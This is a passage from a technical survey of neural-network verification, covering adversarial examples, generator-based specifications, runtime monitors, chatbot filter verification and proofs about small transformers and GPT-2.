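| CIFAR-10 | 128 of 3,072 | 6.2 | 4.9 | 4% | 4% |
| ImageNet | 3,584 of 150,528 | 5.7 | 6.5 | 2% | 2% |

Only CIFAR-10 shows more off-manifold sensitivity than the baseline predicts, and MNIST shows less. The experiments support the claim that the nearest errors lie off the manifold, but they are much weaker evidence for the model's distinctive claim, that training favors those directions. The approximate manifold is also crude. The autoencoder's reconstructions of ImageNet pictures were on average 38.8 away from the originals, while the adversarial examples were about 0.15 away. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the approximation covered only two classes.

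The main rival explanation comes from a 2019 experiment by Andrew Ilyas and co-authors. Simplified to two classes, their method was to alter cat pictures until a network classified them as guacamole, and guacamole pictures until it classified them as cats, and then to train a new network on the altered pictures with these wrong labels. None of the training pictures labelled "cat" looked like a cat, yet the new network classified many ordinary cat pictures correctly. Ilyas and co-authors concluded that the alterations contain real information about the class, in patterns that people don't notice. Shamir and colleagues reply that the altered pictures form a shifted copy of the manifold, and that a boundary fitted to that copy ends up close to the old one.

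They regard the two accounts as complementary, but the accounts have different implications for a specification. If the patterns occur in ordinary photographs and help to predict their class, then ordinary photographs vary in those directions, so the directions belong to M. A proof about M would then have to cover at least some adversarial examples. If the directions are off M, the proof could leave out all adversarial examples. An autoencoder can't show which is the case, because it discards variation too slight to matter for the reconstruction.

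### When does a robust classifier exist?

Some theorems seem to show that no classifier can be robust. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) considers two classes on a sphere in n dimensions and shows that, for at least one of them, a random point has an adversarial example within distance ε with probability at least

1 − A e^(−(n − 1)ε²/2),

where A is proportional to the highest density of that class. With n = 500, ε = 0.2 and A = 1, the probability is above 99.99%. But if the class is packed into a small part of the sphere, A may be a million, and the formula then gives a negative number, which is no constraint at all.

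Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, turn this exception into a general condition. They scale the data to fit in a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. If some classifier has an error rate of at most δ even under attacks of Euclidean size ε, then for at least one class, a share 1 − δ of the inputs must lie in a set with volume at most C e^(−nε), where C is the volume of the region that the classifier assigns to that class. For n = 784 and ε = 0.1, the set fills at most about 10⁻³⁴ of the region.

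Concentration alone isn't enough to guarantee a robust classifier, because two classes could be concentrated in the same place. Pal and colleagues therefore also require the classes to be separated. Each class must have its own set containing a share 1 − δ of its inputs, and at most a share γ of the class's inputs may lie within 2ε of another class's set. There is then a classifier whose error under attack is at most δ + γ. It assigns to each class everything within ε of that class's set, after removing the overlaps.

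Data near well-separated low-dimensional manifolds satisfy both requirements, so the impossibility argument doesn't apply to them. But small volume doesn't imply low dimension, so robust human vision doesn't show that images are low-dimensional. The theorem also gives no general way to find a robust classifier. In the two-point example, one exists, with w₂ = 0, but gradient descent doesn't find it.

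### A test on current networks

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied how much of pixel space networks assign to each class. They started from random static and adjusted it until a network was more than 90% confident that it showed, say, a cat. They repeated this many times and measured how widely the resulting images varied.

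The main measure, the participation ratio, is the effective number of directions in which the images vary. It is 10 if they vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the rest. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, with 94.8% accuracy on clean images and 0% under attack, it was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For real photographs of one class, it was about 10. Nearly all the images that the network classified as cats with high confidence looked like static.

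Among 18 networks, those that were more accurate under attack had lower participation ratios, but even the most robust averaged about 250. In the few classes where the ratio fell to around 100, some of the images began to look like real horses, dogs and deer. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, behaved like the ordinary classifier. Its ratio was as high for a string of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

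Salvatore and colleagues infer that a network can't be robust until its classes have about as few dimensions as people's do. But the region a network assigns to a class always extends in all 3,072 directions, because a network that is more than 90% confident about an image is also more than 90% confident about every image close enough to it. This must be true of a robust network, whose region has to contain a full ball around each real image. The participation ratio, their measure of dimension, describes how widely the samples spread, which partly depends on the search that produces them. The search starts from static, which varies in every direction, and stops almost where it started if the confident region is close by. High participation ratios and short distances from static to the confident region therefore go together partly by construction.

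The experiment still shows directly that accurate networks classify vast numbers of clearly unrealistic inputs with high confidence, and that training for robustness reduces this but does not eliminate it.

### Which inputs should the proof cover?

In the two-point example, the classifier with w = (1, 5) satisfies a specification that requires the right answer at every point (x₁, 0) with x₁ between 0.5 and 1.5. It violates one that requires the right answer everywhere within 0.2 of (1, 0). An attacker who can alter the second coordinate can therefore fool the classifier even though it provably meets the first specification, but if nothing ever alters that coordinate, the counterexample to the second specification is harmless.

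The same choice arises for images. A proof that covers only M omits the off-manifold changes that make up most known attacks, however one describes M to a verifier. A proof over full balls includes those changes, but it must also cover enormous numbers of inputs that may never occur, any one of which can make the proof fail.

Covering the balls also takes more training data. On their synthetic letters, Stutz and colleagues found that adversarial training needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as many images to reach the accuracy of ordinary training. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) compared several defences on three image tasks at different resolutions, and adversarial training still produced the most robust network in every case but one.

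One can combine the two by requiring the right answer within distance r of every point of M. An input within r of M is within η + r of some sample, so the covering argument still works if L holds over the whole space and the margin at each sample exceeds √2 × L × (η + r). The guarantee then applies to new images as well as those already collected, and to every attack of size up to r.

How large r should be depends on what can disturb the input. Accidental noise is much less dangerous than an attack of the same size, because its direction is random. In 784 dimensions, a random disturbance typically has only about 1/28 of its length along the direction that most affects the output, so for a roughly linear network it must be about 28 times as large as an attack to have the same effect. For a camera that nobody can tamper with, a proof over full balls may be much stronger than safety requires,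 and a bound on the probability of failure may be more useful. If somebody can edit the image file, the proof should cover off-manifold inputs too.

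## How can "realistic inputs" be written into a specification?

A verifier needs a precondition P in a form it can process, usually a box or a few linear inequalities. Nobody can describe the set of realistic images that way, so researchers substitute a set they can describe, such as the regions around known images, the outputs of a generative model, the region where a density model assigns high density, or the inputs that switch particular neurons on or off. Each substitute rests on an assumption about real data, and if that assumption is false, the proof may be correct but cover the wrong inputs.

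### Small balls around known images

The simplest substitute, taken from local robustness, is to let P be the union of small balls around the training images. Every image in a ball must get the label of the image at its centre, and the verifier runs once per ball. This assumes that future inputs will fall inside the balls.

*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2023) reports that, on MNIST, provable balls around the training images cover 0% of the test images. Distance is measured as the largest change to any pixel. In one example, the training image nearest to a test image of a 1 was 0.53 away, but there was an adversarial example only 0.2 from that training image. A ball around the training image in which the classification provably stays the same must therefore have a radius below 0.2, which is too small to reach the test image.

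Better verifiers would not solve this. By the same measure, every image with brightness values between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of a plain grey image. If the balls had radius 0.53, the ball around an image of the digit 0 and the ball around an image of the digit 1 would both contain the grey image. The specification would then require two different answers for one input, so no network could satisfy it. The distance measure is part of the problem. Shifting a digit sideways by a pixel or two can turn black pixels white, a distance of nearly 1, although a person would hardly notice.

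### A generator in front of the network

A generative model G turns a short latent vector z into an image. G is usually a neural network too, so its output can feed straight into the network f that needs checking. Together they form one larger network, and the specification becomes:

for all z in Z: Q(f(G(z)))

Here Z is a box of latent vectors, so the verifier again has a few inputs with known ranges, as with ACAS Xu. This assumes that G can generate every realistic image, or a close approximation of it.

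A *conditional* generator also makes the postcondition Q easier to write. Some of the generator's inputs set what the picture should show, such as the distance to a car. Q can then compare the network's answer with that input, so nobody has to define the right answer in terms of pixels.

Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, a different team from the one that verified ACAS Xu, applied this to an aircraft that steers itself along a runway. A network looks at a picture from a camera on the wing and estimates two numbers, the distance p from the centre line and the heading error θ. The steering angle is then −0.74p − 0.44θ. The team trained a generator on 10,000 pictures from a flight simulator and verified the whole control loop:

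1. The generator has four inputs: p, θ and two latent numbers for everything else, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view.
2. The possible values of p and θ form a rectangle, which the team divided into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier bounds the steering angle over every position in the cell and all values of the latent numbers.
3. The equations of motion then give the cells that the aircraft could reach next.
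4. Repeating step 3 shows where the aircraft could be at any later time.

The proof guarantees that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it if the heading error is reasonably small. If the aircraft starts within 10 degrees of the right heading, it reaches a small region near the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there. Step 2 allows any latent values at every moment, so the guarantee covers every possible sequence of generated pictures.

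This is a stronger kind of result than Property 3 of ACAS Xu, which concerned a single run of a network, but the images are tiny. According to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), the team reduced the original images from 200 × 360 colour pixels (216,000 numbers) to 8 × 16 grey pixels (128 numbers) to make verification tractable.

The team also had to simplify the generator, because most verifiers accept only plain ReLU networks. Their first small generator drew only the stretches of runway between the dashes, an example of *mode collapse*, in which a generator produces only a few kinds of image. They then succeeded by training a small network to copy a larger, better generator.

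The latent numbers originally ranged from −1 to 1. The team found in the first verification results that the generator often drew flawed pictures near the ends of this range, so they cut it to between −0.8 and 0.8. The cut was reasonable, and they report that the generator matched the training pictures about as well as before. However, anyone can make a failing property pass by shrinking Z far enough, so readers of such a proof need to know how Z was chosen.

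The annual verification competition has included a benchmark of this type, called cGAN. A generator produces an image of the view from a car with another vehicle ahead. It has five inputs, one for the distance to that vehicle and four for the rest of the scene. A second network estimates the distance from the image, and the specification requires this estimate to be close to the distance given to the generator. The verifier therefore works with five inputs instead of thousands of pixels, but it must still propagate bounds through all the layers of both networks.

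### Regions built from driving data

A box is a crude choice of Z, because it may include latent vectors that match no real image. In *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, Parameshwaran and Wang (2025) build Z from data instead. They collected 80 × 64-pixel images in a driving simulator and trained an autoencoder to compress each one to eight numbers. They then grouped the images by steering angle, with those that call for a left turn in one group, for example. For each group, Z is the smallest convex shape (a polytope) that contains the group's latent vectors, slightly enlarged. The controller should steer left for every latent vector in the "left" polytope.

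α,β-CROWN proved all five specifications for both of the controllers they tested, in less than a second each. Checking the two most basic ones directly on pixels took three to five seconds. Parameshwaran and Wang then retrained the autoencoder on pictures with altered brightness or added blur and built new polytopes. Of the 50 resulting checks, 45 succeeded. The failures included one of the basic safety specifications, for the larger controller, when brightness varied by up to 50%.

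Parameshwaran and Wang describe the steering labels as the actions the controller should take, recorded while the simulator's autopilot drove. But the formula that defines each group uses the controller's own output. If the controller wrongly steered left on some right-hand bends, the formula would put those bends in the "left" group, and the proof would confirm only that the controller is consistent. The polytope also includes the space between data points, and Parameshwaran and Wang assume that every image decoded from there requires the same steering as its neighbours. If that is wrong, a check may fail because the region was badly chosen rather than because the controller is at fault.

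Placing a decoder in front of the network also makes the verifier's task larger. *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications* (Hanspal and Lomuscio, 2023) avoids most of this extra work by attaching a small invertible encoder to a middle layer of the network. A set of latent vectors then maps back to a set of values at that layer, and only the layers after it need verification. The decoder is used only to turn counterexamples into images. However, the network's own early layers help define the specification, so if those layers can't distinguish two images, the specification can't either.

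### Excluding unlikely inputs

Generators usually take random latent vectors, most of which lie near the centre of the latent space. This suggests choosing Z by probability, so that it contains, say, the most likely 99% of inputs.

In *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs* (2021), Toledo, Shriver and colleagues defined Z as the box in which every latent variable is within c standard deviations of its mean. They tested 93 models of the data, 91 for a classifier of clothing images and two for a network that steers a drone. Many of the counterexamples found with a model looked like boots, trousers or sandals, while those found without one looked like static.

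One verifier, nnenum, also proved properties that no tool had proved without a model. It succeeded in 25 of its 100 runs (20 properties, five runs each). A typical property was that if the network classifies a picture as a sneaker, it should rank "sandal" above "shirt". But the model in those proofs had only two latent numbers, so the proofs cover a two-dimensional family of pictures. It also had a single hidden layer of 24 neurons. Toledo and colleagues chose this small design so that every verifier could run. The verifiers could not handle the larger models, so for those the researchers only searched for counterexamples.

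The outcome depended heavily on the choice of Z. With one clothing model and the same classifier throughout, the search found counterexamples in 25 of 100 runs at c = 0.25 and in 95 of 100 at c = 1.25.

The share of inputs inside the box also depends on the number of latent dimensions. A box that extends three standard deviations from the mean in each dimension contains 99.5% of random latent vectors if there are two dimensions. With 512 dimensions, as in the drone models, it would contain only 25%, because a vector falls outside the box if any one of its numbers does. Extending the box to five standard deviations would raise the share to 99.97%.

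A generator's most likely latent vectors don't always produce its most likely images, because it may stretch some parts of the latent space more than others. *VeriFlow* (Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, 2024) solves this with a *flow*, an invertible generative model with as many latent numbers as pixels. It uses only layers that scale all volumes by the same factor, so the most likely images are exactly those that come from the most likely latent vectors.

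A flow in two dimensions shows how this works. Let the latent numbers z₁ and z₂ have density ¼ e^(−|z₁| − |z₂|), and let the flow be

x₁ = z₁, x₂ = z₂ + ReLU(z₁)

Subtracting ReLU(x₁) from x₂ undoes the flow. The flow moves points up by an amount that depends only on x₁, so it preserves area. The most likely 99% of latent vectors form the diamond |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 6.64, and the most likely 99% of inputs are therefore the image of that diamond. The diamond has straight sides, so a verifier that works with linear inequalities can represent it exactly. The more usual bell-shaped density would give a disc. Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 version of the competition's specification format allows nonlinear conditions. A specification can therefore now describe a disc, but a verifier still has to be able to handle it.

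Abu Zaid and colleagues tried this on MNIST digits reduced to 10 × 10 pixels, with a separate flow for each digit. When they searched for images that a classifier labels with low confidence, the verifier returned static without the flow and recognisable 7s and 8s with it. The proofs cover only part of the densest 1% of the images that the flow generates for the digit 0. As the region to be verified grew, the exact verifier, Marabou, reached its 200-second limit on a case that a cruder method proved in 20 milliseconds.

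Unlike a generator with a few latent numbers, a flow has as many latent inputs as the data has dimensions, so a full-size MNIST digit would give the verifier 784 of them.

### Activation patterns

Geng and colleagues define P through the network. They pass all training images of a digit through it and note which neurons are on for at least a share δ of the images and which are off for at least that share. This list is the digit's activation pattern, and P contains every input that produces it. Fixing a neuron as on or off also makes its ReLU stable, which makes verification easier.

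For the digit 1, they obtained these results on MNIST's test images:

| δ | 1s that follow the pattern (of 1,135) | Other digits that follow it (of 8,865) | Does the network label every input with this pattern a 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 (99%) | 8 | no |
| 0.99 | 959 (84%) | 0 | yes, proved |
| 0.95 | 456 (40%) | 0 | yes, proved |
| 0.90 | 126 (11%) | 0 | yes, proved |

Geng and colleagues proved the case δ = 0.99. Lowering δ only adds neurons to the pattern, so the proof also applies to the last two rows. They also proved that at δ = 0.99 no input can follow the patterns of two different digits.

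Coverage of 84% is much better than 0%, and the theorem holds for every input in the pixel space that satisfies P, however far it is from the training data. But the theorem only guarantees that the network will label these inputs as 1s. Static that activates the right neurons also satisfies P, so the network will label it a 1 too. The evidence that inputs with this pattern really are 1s comes from the test images, where none of the 8,865 images of other digits had the pattern.

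A second network can also define P. *Neurosymbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* proposes a specification language in which logical formulas may contain arbitrary networks. For example, P could require that a separately trained detector reports a stop sign. The proof then establishes that the two networks agree, but it doesn't cover any stop sign that the detector misses.

### When does a proof about generated images cover real ones?

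Sometimes there is no gap between generated and real inputs. In *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models*, Giacomarra, Paoletti and colleagues (2025) verify a generator that produces plans for an autonomous system. They search for boxes of latent vectors from which every plan provably meets the requirements, then restrict the generator to those boxes. The program selects the latent vectors itself, so it never has to handle one from outside the boxes.

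A camera gives no such control. To transfer a proof from generated images to real ones, let m(x) be the margin by which the right answer at x beats the runner-up. The proof carries over to a real input x if, for some distance η:

1. some z in Z gives an image G(z) within η of x, and the correct answer for both is the same;
2. the margin m has Lipschitz constant L;
3. the verifier has proved that m(G(z)) > L × η for every z in Z.

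This is the earlier covering argument with generated images in place of training samples. Moving from G(z) to x changes the margin by at most L × η, so the classifier still gives the right answer at x if the verified margin exceeds that amount. With L = 10 and η = 0.05, the verified margin must exceed 0.5. A verifier can check a continuous range of generated images at once, so the argument no longer needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the dimension.

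For a controller, L bounds the change in the steering angle instead, so one would widen the range of angles in each cell by L × η and recompute where the aircraft can go.

An η of 0.05 is so small that rounding alone can move an MNIST image that far in Euclidean distance. The autoencoder that Shamir and colleagues used for ImageNet produced reconstructions that were 38.8 from the originals on average, so with L = 10 the margin would have to exceed 388. Networks built to have a small Lipschitz constant would need much smaller margins, but the generator's error remains the main obstacle for detailed images.

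The verifier could instead add the error to the specification directly, by proving the property for G(z) + e with every e of length up to η. This avoids the need for L but adds an input for every pixel, so in the taxiing example the verifier would have 132 inputs instead of four. Sydney Katz and colleagues leave this combination to future work.

### Estimating η from samples

Nobody can check condition 1 for every real input. One can only measure how far each image in a sample of real images is from the nearest generated image.

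Sydney Katz and colleagues did this for the taxiing generator. For each training picture, they used a verification tool to find the closest picture the generator can produce for the same aircraft position. Fixing the position ensures the correct answer is the same for both pictures, as condition 1 requires. But the generator had learned from these training pictures, so new ones may well be farther from anything it can produce.

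Fresh images give a statistical bound on q, the share of real images that lie farther than η from every suitable generated image. The probability that n independent fresh images all lie within η of a suitable generated image is (1 − q)ⁿ. If this happens with n = 3,000, then with 95% confidence q is at most about 3/3,000, or 0.1%, since a larger q would produce this result less than 5% of the time.

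For a safety-critical system, 0.1% is high. A camera that takes ten pictures a second takes 36,000 an hour, and the proof might not cover up to 36 of them. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million samples. Mangal, Nori and Orso, in *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling*, warn that estimating rare failures by sampling alone may take prohibitively many samples. The samples must also be independent. Five minutes of video at ten frames a second contains 3,000 pictures, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the video is equivalent to far fewer than 3,000 independent samples.

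If only the error rate under one fixed distribution matters, testing is simpler than a proof and just as good. If the network labels 3,000 fresh images correctly, the same calculation bounds its error rate at 0.1% without a generator or a verifier.

The proof is more useful than a tested error rate when conditions change, because it holds for every z in Z, however often each occurs. If the runway's dashes have worn away and pictures without them become ten times as common, the tested error rate may no longer apply, but the proof still covers every picture close to one the generator can produce. It also covers rare combinations that a random sample would miss, and it supports guarantees about a whole journey, such as staying on the runway, which are hard to establish from separate pictures.

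### What a generator leaves out

A sample can easily miss a rare kind of image. If one image in 2,000 shows the runway under snow, a sample of 3,000 has a 22% chance of containing none, and a generator that can't produce snowy images would then pass the check.

Hanspal and Lomuscio point out that if a decoder fails to reproduce some attribute, verification may also make the network look more robust to changes in that attribute than it is. Suppose somebody wants to prove that a face classifier ignores glasses, but the decoder produces the same face without glasses for every latent vector. The proof will succeed without covering any face with glasses.

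The shape of the latent space causes a different problem. If real 2s and 8s form separate pieces, as Brown and colleagues suspect, a generator that maps one connected box in the latent space to both digits must also produce images in between. The classifier's output must change somewhere among these images, so a verifier that checks for a clear margin will find a counterexample that is neither digit. One remedy is to use a separate generator for each class, as in VeriFlow, although a class may itself consist of several pieces.

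A flow is more restricted because it is invertible. Its set of likely images is a bent and stretched ball, with no holes. Pictures of a cup turning through 360 degrees form a closed loop. The ball can't match a thin tube around that loop, so it must either leave a gap in the loop or include unrealistic images from the middle.

A generator with too few latent inputs can't reproduce all the ways real images vary. Most of the generators in these proofs have between two and eight inputs, while estimates of MNIST's dimension range from about ten to 150. The distance η has to cover the remaining variation, which raises the margin the verifier must prove.

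The measurements of η do not apply to a new environment. The taxiing pictures all came from one 200-metre stretch of one simulated runway, and Sydney Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to later work. For a different airport, somebody would have to collect new pictures, measure η again and probably retrain the generator.

### Checking each input as it arrives

Some of these problems become less serious if the system checks condition 1 while it runs. A *runtime monitor* is a separate program that examines each input and triggers a fallback, such as stopping the aircraft, when the proof does not cover that input.

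For a proof based on a generator, a monitor could work like this:

1. An encoder proposes a latent vector z for the new image x.
2. The monitor checks that z lies in Z, runs the generator and measures the distance from G(z) to x.
3. If the distance is at most η, the system uses the network's answer. Otherwise it switches to the fallback.

The encoder doesn't have to be reliable. The monitor measures the distance itself, so a bad proposal can only cause a false alarm. The share of images farther than η from the generator's output affects how often the fallback takes over, but not whether the proof applies. The monitor also limits attacks that push an image off the manifold. It rejects an altered image that is more than η from everything the generator can produce, and the verified margin already covers alterations that stay closer.

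Activation patterns are even easier to monitor, since running the network once shows whether an input follows the pattern. However, at δ = 0.99, only 78% of MNIST's test images follow the pattern of their own digit, so the monitor would send about 22% of ordinary digits to the fallback.

Frequent rejections are acceptable only if the fallback is safe and causes little disruption. A taxiing aircraft can stop and wait for a pilot, but an aircraft in flight can't. In 2020, Darren Cofer and co-authors published work on runtime assurance for learning-based taxiing. An attacker who can't fool the network may still be able to trigger the fallback repeatedly.

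A monitor can measure the distance between two images but cannot determine whether the correct output is the same for both. In an 8 × 16 pixel image, a small animal on the runway might change two or three pixels slightly. The image could then lie within η of an image of an empty runway and pass the check.

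## What can be proved about language models?

Distance is an even poorer guide to meaning in text than in images. Inserting "not" into a sentence can reverse the right answer. The specifications so far also mostly let an input change by any amount up to some ε, but text can't change continuously, because the smallest possible edit is a single character.

### The embedding gap

A language model looks up a vector for each token of its input, and the rest of the network works with these vectors. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 50,257 tokens, each with a vector of 768 numbers. No other point in that 768-dimensional space corresponds to a token, which is also why the manifold test on token embeddings was hard to interpret. A small ball around one token's vector contains infinitely many other vectors, but usually none of them belongs to a token.

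Cordeiro and colleagues call this mismatch the *embedding gap*. It arises whenever a specification is about meaningful objects but the network accepts any list of numbers. Their simplest example is an input x with two possible values, Yes and No, encoded as 1 and 0. A verifier could check each value separately, but 20 such inputs would give about a million combinations. The usual solution is to require only that 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, so the verifier also has to check values such as 0.97, which represent neither Yes nor No.

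The extra values can make a true property unprovable. Take the network

y = ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x)

and the specification y ≥ 0.4. The output is 0.5 for both Yes and No, so the property holds for every real input. On the interval it fails, because y = 0 at x = 0.5. If a proof over the interval does succeed, however, it certainly covers Yes and No. Enlarging a known list of inputs is therefore safe, although it may cost the proof.

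Text usually comes without such a list. According to *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025), there are about 10⁹⁰ possible sequences of 20 tokens, which is too many to check. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues that Lipschitz bounds don't fit text well either. They limit how much the output can change when the input moves slightly, but even the smallest edit to a text makes the input jump from one token's vector to another's.

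### Regions built from reworded sentences

One response is to draw a region around the vectors of several sentences that mean the same thing, and hope that new sentences with that meaning fall inside it. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, tested this on two filters for chatbots. One filter should recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, since proposed laws would require an honest answer. Its dataset has 6,800 sentences, half of which ask this question, clearly or ambiguously. The other filter should recognise medical questions, so the chatbot can decline to answer them. Its dataset has 2,917 queries, 1,417 of them medical.

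Each filter has two parts. Sentence-BERT, an embedding model with 22 million parameters, turns each sentence into a vector. A small classifier with 30 inputs and 128 ReLUs then makes the decision. The annual verification competition has a benchmark of this kind, safeNLP, whose networks also have 30 inputs, and about 4,000 parameters. The proofs cover only the classifier and take the embedding model's output as given.

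Casadio and colleagues compared cubes around single sentences with boxes around a sentence and its reworded versions. For the robot questions, they reworded by simple edits such as deleting a word, changing the word order or changing the tense. For the medical ones, they used Polyjuice, a language model that rewrites sentences. They also generated thousands of further variants and counted how many fell inside at least one region. These are the results for an ordinarily trained classifier and the verifier ERAN:

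| Questions | Region around each sentence | Unseen variants inside some region | Regions proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | cube, ε = 0.005 | 1.95% | 88.67% |
| Robot | cube, ε = 0.05 | 38.47% | 0.00% |
| Robot | box around reworded versions | 47.67% | 1.80% |
| Medical | cube, ε = 0.005 | 0.09% | 97.86% |
| Medical | cube, ε = 0.05 | 28.49% | 5.00% |
| Medical | box around reworded versions | 28.74% | 50.09% |

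The small cubes are easy to verify because they contain almost nothing. For the medical questions, the 989 cubes together contained 10 of the 11,209 unseen variants. A single box drawn around all the robot questions, then shrunk to exclude the other class, contained 50.91% of the variants but was impossible to verify.

Boxes around reworded sentences do better than cubes of a similar size, so shape matters as well as volume. In the medical case, the boxes have about 200 times the volume of the larger cubes and contain hardly any more variants, yet ERAN verified ten times as many boxes as cubes. Presumably the boxes extend in directions that don't change the right answer.

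ERAN is incomplete, so some of its failures come from loose bounds. Marabou, a complete verifier, proved 11.69% of the boxes for the robot questions and 61.57% for the medical ones. Adversarial training inside the boxes raised these figures to 45.12% and 82.24%. Adding the reworded sentences to the training data didn't work, and in the medical case it lowered the share of boxes proved from 61.57% to 38.22%.

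The coverage figures look better than they are. The 47.67% includes variants inside any of the 3,400 boxes, even boxes for which the proof failed. The unseen variants were also made from the same training sentences as the boxes, with much the same kinds of edit. A question that a user phrases from scratch may well be farther from the boxes.

### When the region contains the wrong sentences

A box can also contain sentences that don't have the intended meaning. Casadio and colleagues used Vicuna, an open chatbot from 2023, to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" One result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is no longer a question about whether the chatbot is human. If both sentences lie in a verified box, the proof guarantees that the filter will misclassify the second one.

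They call this an embedding error. It can come from a rewording that changes the meaning, as here, or from an embedding model that places unrelated sentences close together. Nobody can convert a box back into sentences to check for such errors, because the embedding works in only one direction.

Casadio and colleagues verify only the class that should trigger the filter, because errors there do less harm. A sentence included in that box by mistake causes an unnecessary refusal. If the box represented sentences that should pass, a sentence included by mistake could be a dangerous one verified as safe.

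Robust training shifted the robot filter in the same direction. On the test set, the filter caught 99% of robot questions, up from 91%, but the share of its alarms that were false rose from 4% to 15%. With two larger embedding models, of 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, the boxes had far greater volumes and Marabou verified fewer of them.

### Listing the sentences in advance

The embedding gap is less of a problem when P starts from an explicit set of sentences. Suppose each word in a 20-word review has five acceptable versions, the original and four synonyms. That gives 5²⁰ possible reviews, or about 95 trillion. A verifier can enclose the five vectors at each position in a box and propagate all 20 boxes through the network at once. If the proof succeeds, it covers all of those reviews. As with Yes and No, the meaningless vectors in the boxes can make the proof fail, but they can't invalidate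 a proof that succeeds.

Casadio and colleagues trace this approach to work by Jia and co-authors in 2019, which used interval propagation. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* applies zonotopes to a similar problem, certifying a model's fairness when synonyms replace the original words. This still assumes that the substitutions preserve the right answer, which is sometimes false. For example, changing "good" to "best" can change whether one sentence implies another.

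Size is a more serious limit. In the earlier work surveyed by Casadio and colleagues, methods that give definite proofs had been used on transformers with up to about a million parameters, and *randomised smoothing* on models with up to about a billion. Randomised smoothing runs a model on thousands of randomly altered copies of an input and takes a majority vote. If the majority is large enough, no small change to the input can change the result. But this guarantee applies to the vote, not to the original model, and it has a chance of being wrong, which the surveyed papers set between 0.1% and 5%.

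### Certificates for GPT-2

Attention made even the competition's tiny vision transformers hard to verify. In May 2026, *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* said transformer verification was still at a very early stage. Several papers later that year nevertheless worked with GPT-2, whose smallest version has 124 million parameters.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) goes furthest. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out what algorithm a network's weights carry out. Researchers often establish a finding, such as which earlier words an attention head responds to, on a single input. The paper certifies such findings for every vector in a small neighbourhood of that input. It encloses the possible values in polynomial zonotopes, which can be curved, unlike ordinary zonotopes. Representing each GPT-2 attention score this way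 would take about 590,000 generators (the directions that span the shape), so the method instead computes the score's bounds directly from its formula, in about one second per sample.

The experiments on the first layer covered 480 cases, one for each combination of five texts, 12 attention heads and eight positions per text. Another experiment extended the method to the second layer. CROWN's linear bounds were tighter than those from interval propagation on small models but looser on GPT-2.

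The paper also certifies GPT-2's next-token predictions. Certifying a prediction means proving that the token ranked first for a given text stays ahead of all the others in the 50,257-token vocabulary when the text's input vectors change by a distance of at most ε. The experiment used 50 samples for each value of ε.

Whether such a certificate covers any text besides the original depends on ε. If no other token's vector lies within ε of those in the text, the ball contains only the original text, and the certificate doesn't cover even a single misspelling. Running GPT-2 once on the original would already have shown which token it ranks first. In that case, the certificate is useful mainly for interpretability, or against an attacker who can feed vectors directly into the network.

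Other results concern smaller parts of the model or use looser methods. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) bounds what one attention head contributes in one direction, for example to the gap between two tokens' scores. Other heads and layers also contribute to that gap, so the bound doesn't determine the prediction. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) verifies language models with ordinary zonotopes in the CORA toolbox. Its method is sound but incomplete, and it again works on continuous sets of vectors around a given input.

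*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* instead uses weighted automata, which are simple machines that read a string one token at a time, move between states and assign a number to the whole string. Because they read tokens, they have no embedding gap. A proof about an automaton would apply to the transformer only as far as the two agree.

### A proof that covers every input

If a task is small enough, one can prove something about a model's behavior over every possible input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 tiny transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each model has one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 parameters. The 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs are all equally likely. The property to be proved is a lower bound on accuracy, the share of these inputs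 for which the model gives the right answer.

Running the model on every input gives an exact answer, but this brute-force proof becomes impossible as the inputs get longer. Gross and colleagues therefore looked for shorter proofs based on how the models work. They found that a model gives more attention to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention a number gets by about 3.4, so for the input 3, 9, 7, 10, the model gives about 76% of its attention to the 10, 22% to the 9 and 2% to the 7.

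The first shortcut works because attention takes a weighted average. For the input 50, 12, 30, 7, the simpler inputs are those that end in 7 and are made up of 50, 7 and at most one of 12 and 30. Gross and colleagues prove that if the model is right on all these simpler inputs, it is also right on the original. So it is enough to check inputs with at most three different numbers, however long the sequence.

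Still shorter proofs bound the parts of the model separately. They also replace some tables of weights with simpler approximations and assume that whatever the approximation leaves out does the greatest possible harm. The results, averaged over the 151 models, were:

| Proof | Accuracy proved | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | about 140 trillion |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.31% | about 34 million |
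| Bound the parts separately | 70.2% | about 2 million |
| The same, without a correction for shared inputs | 34.9% | about 2 million |
| Use simpler approximations for two of the parts | 28.3% | about 2 million |

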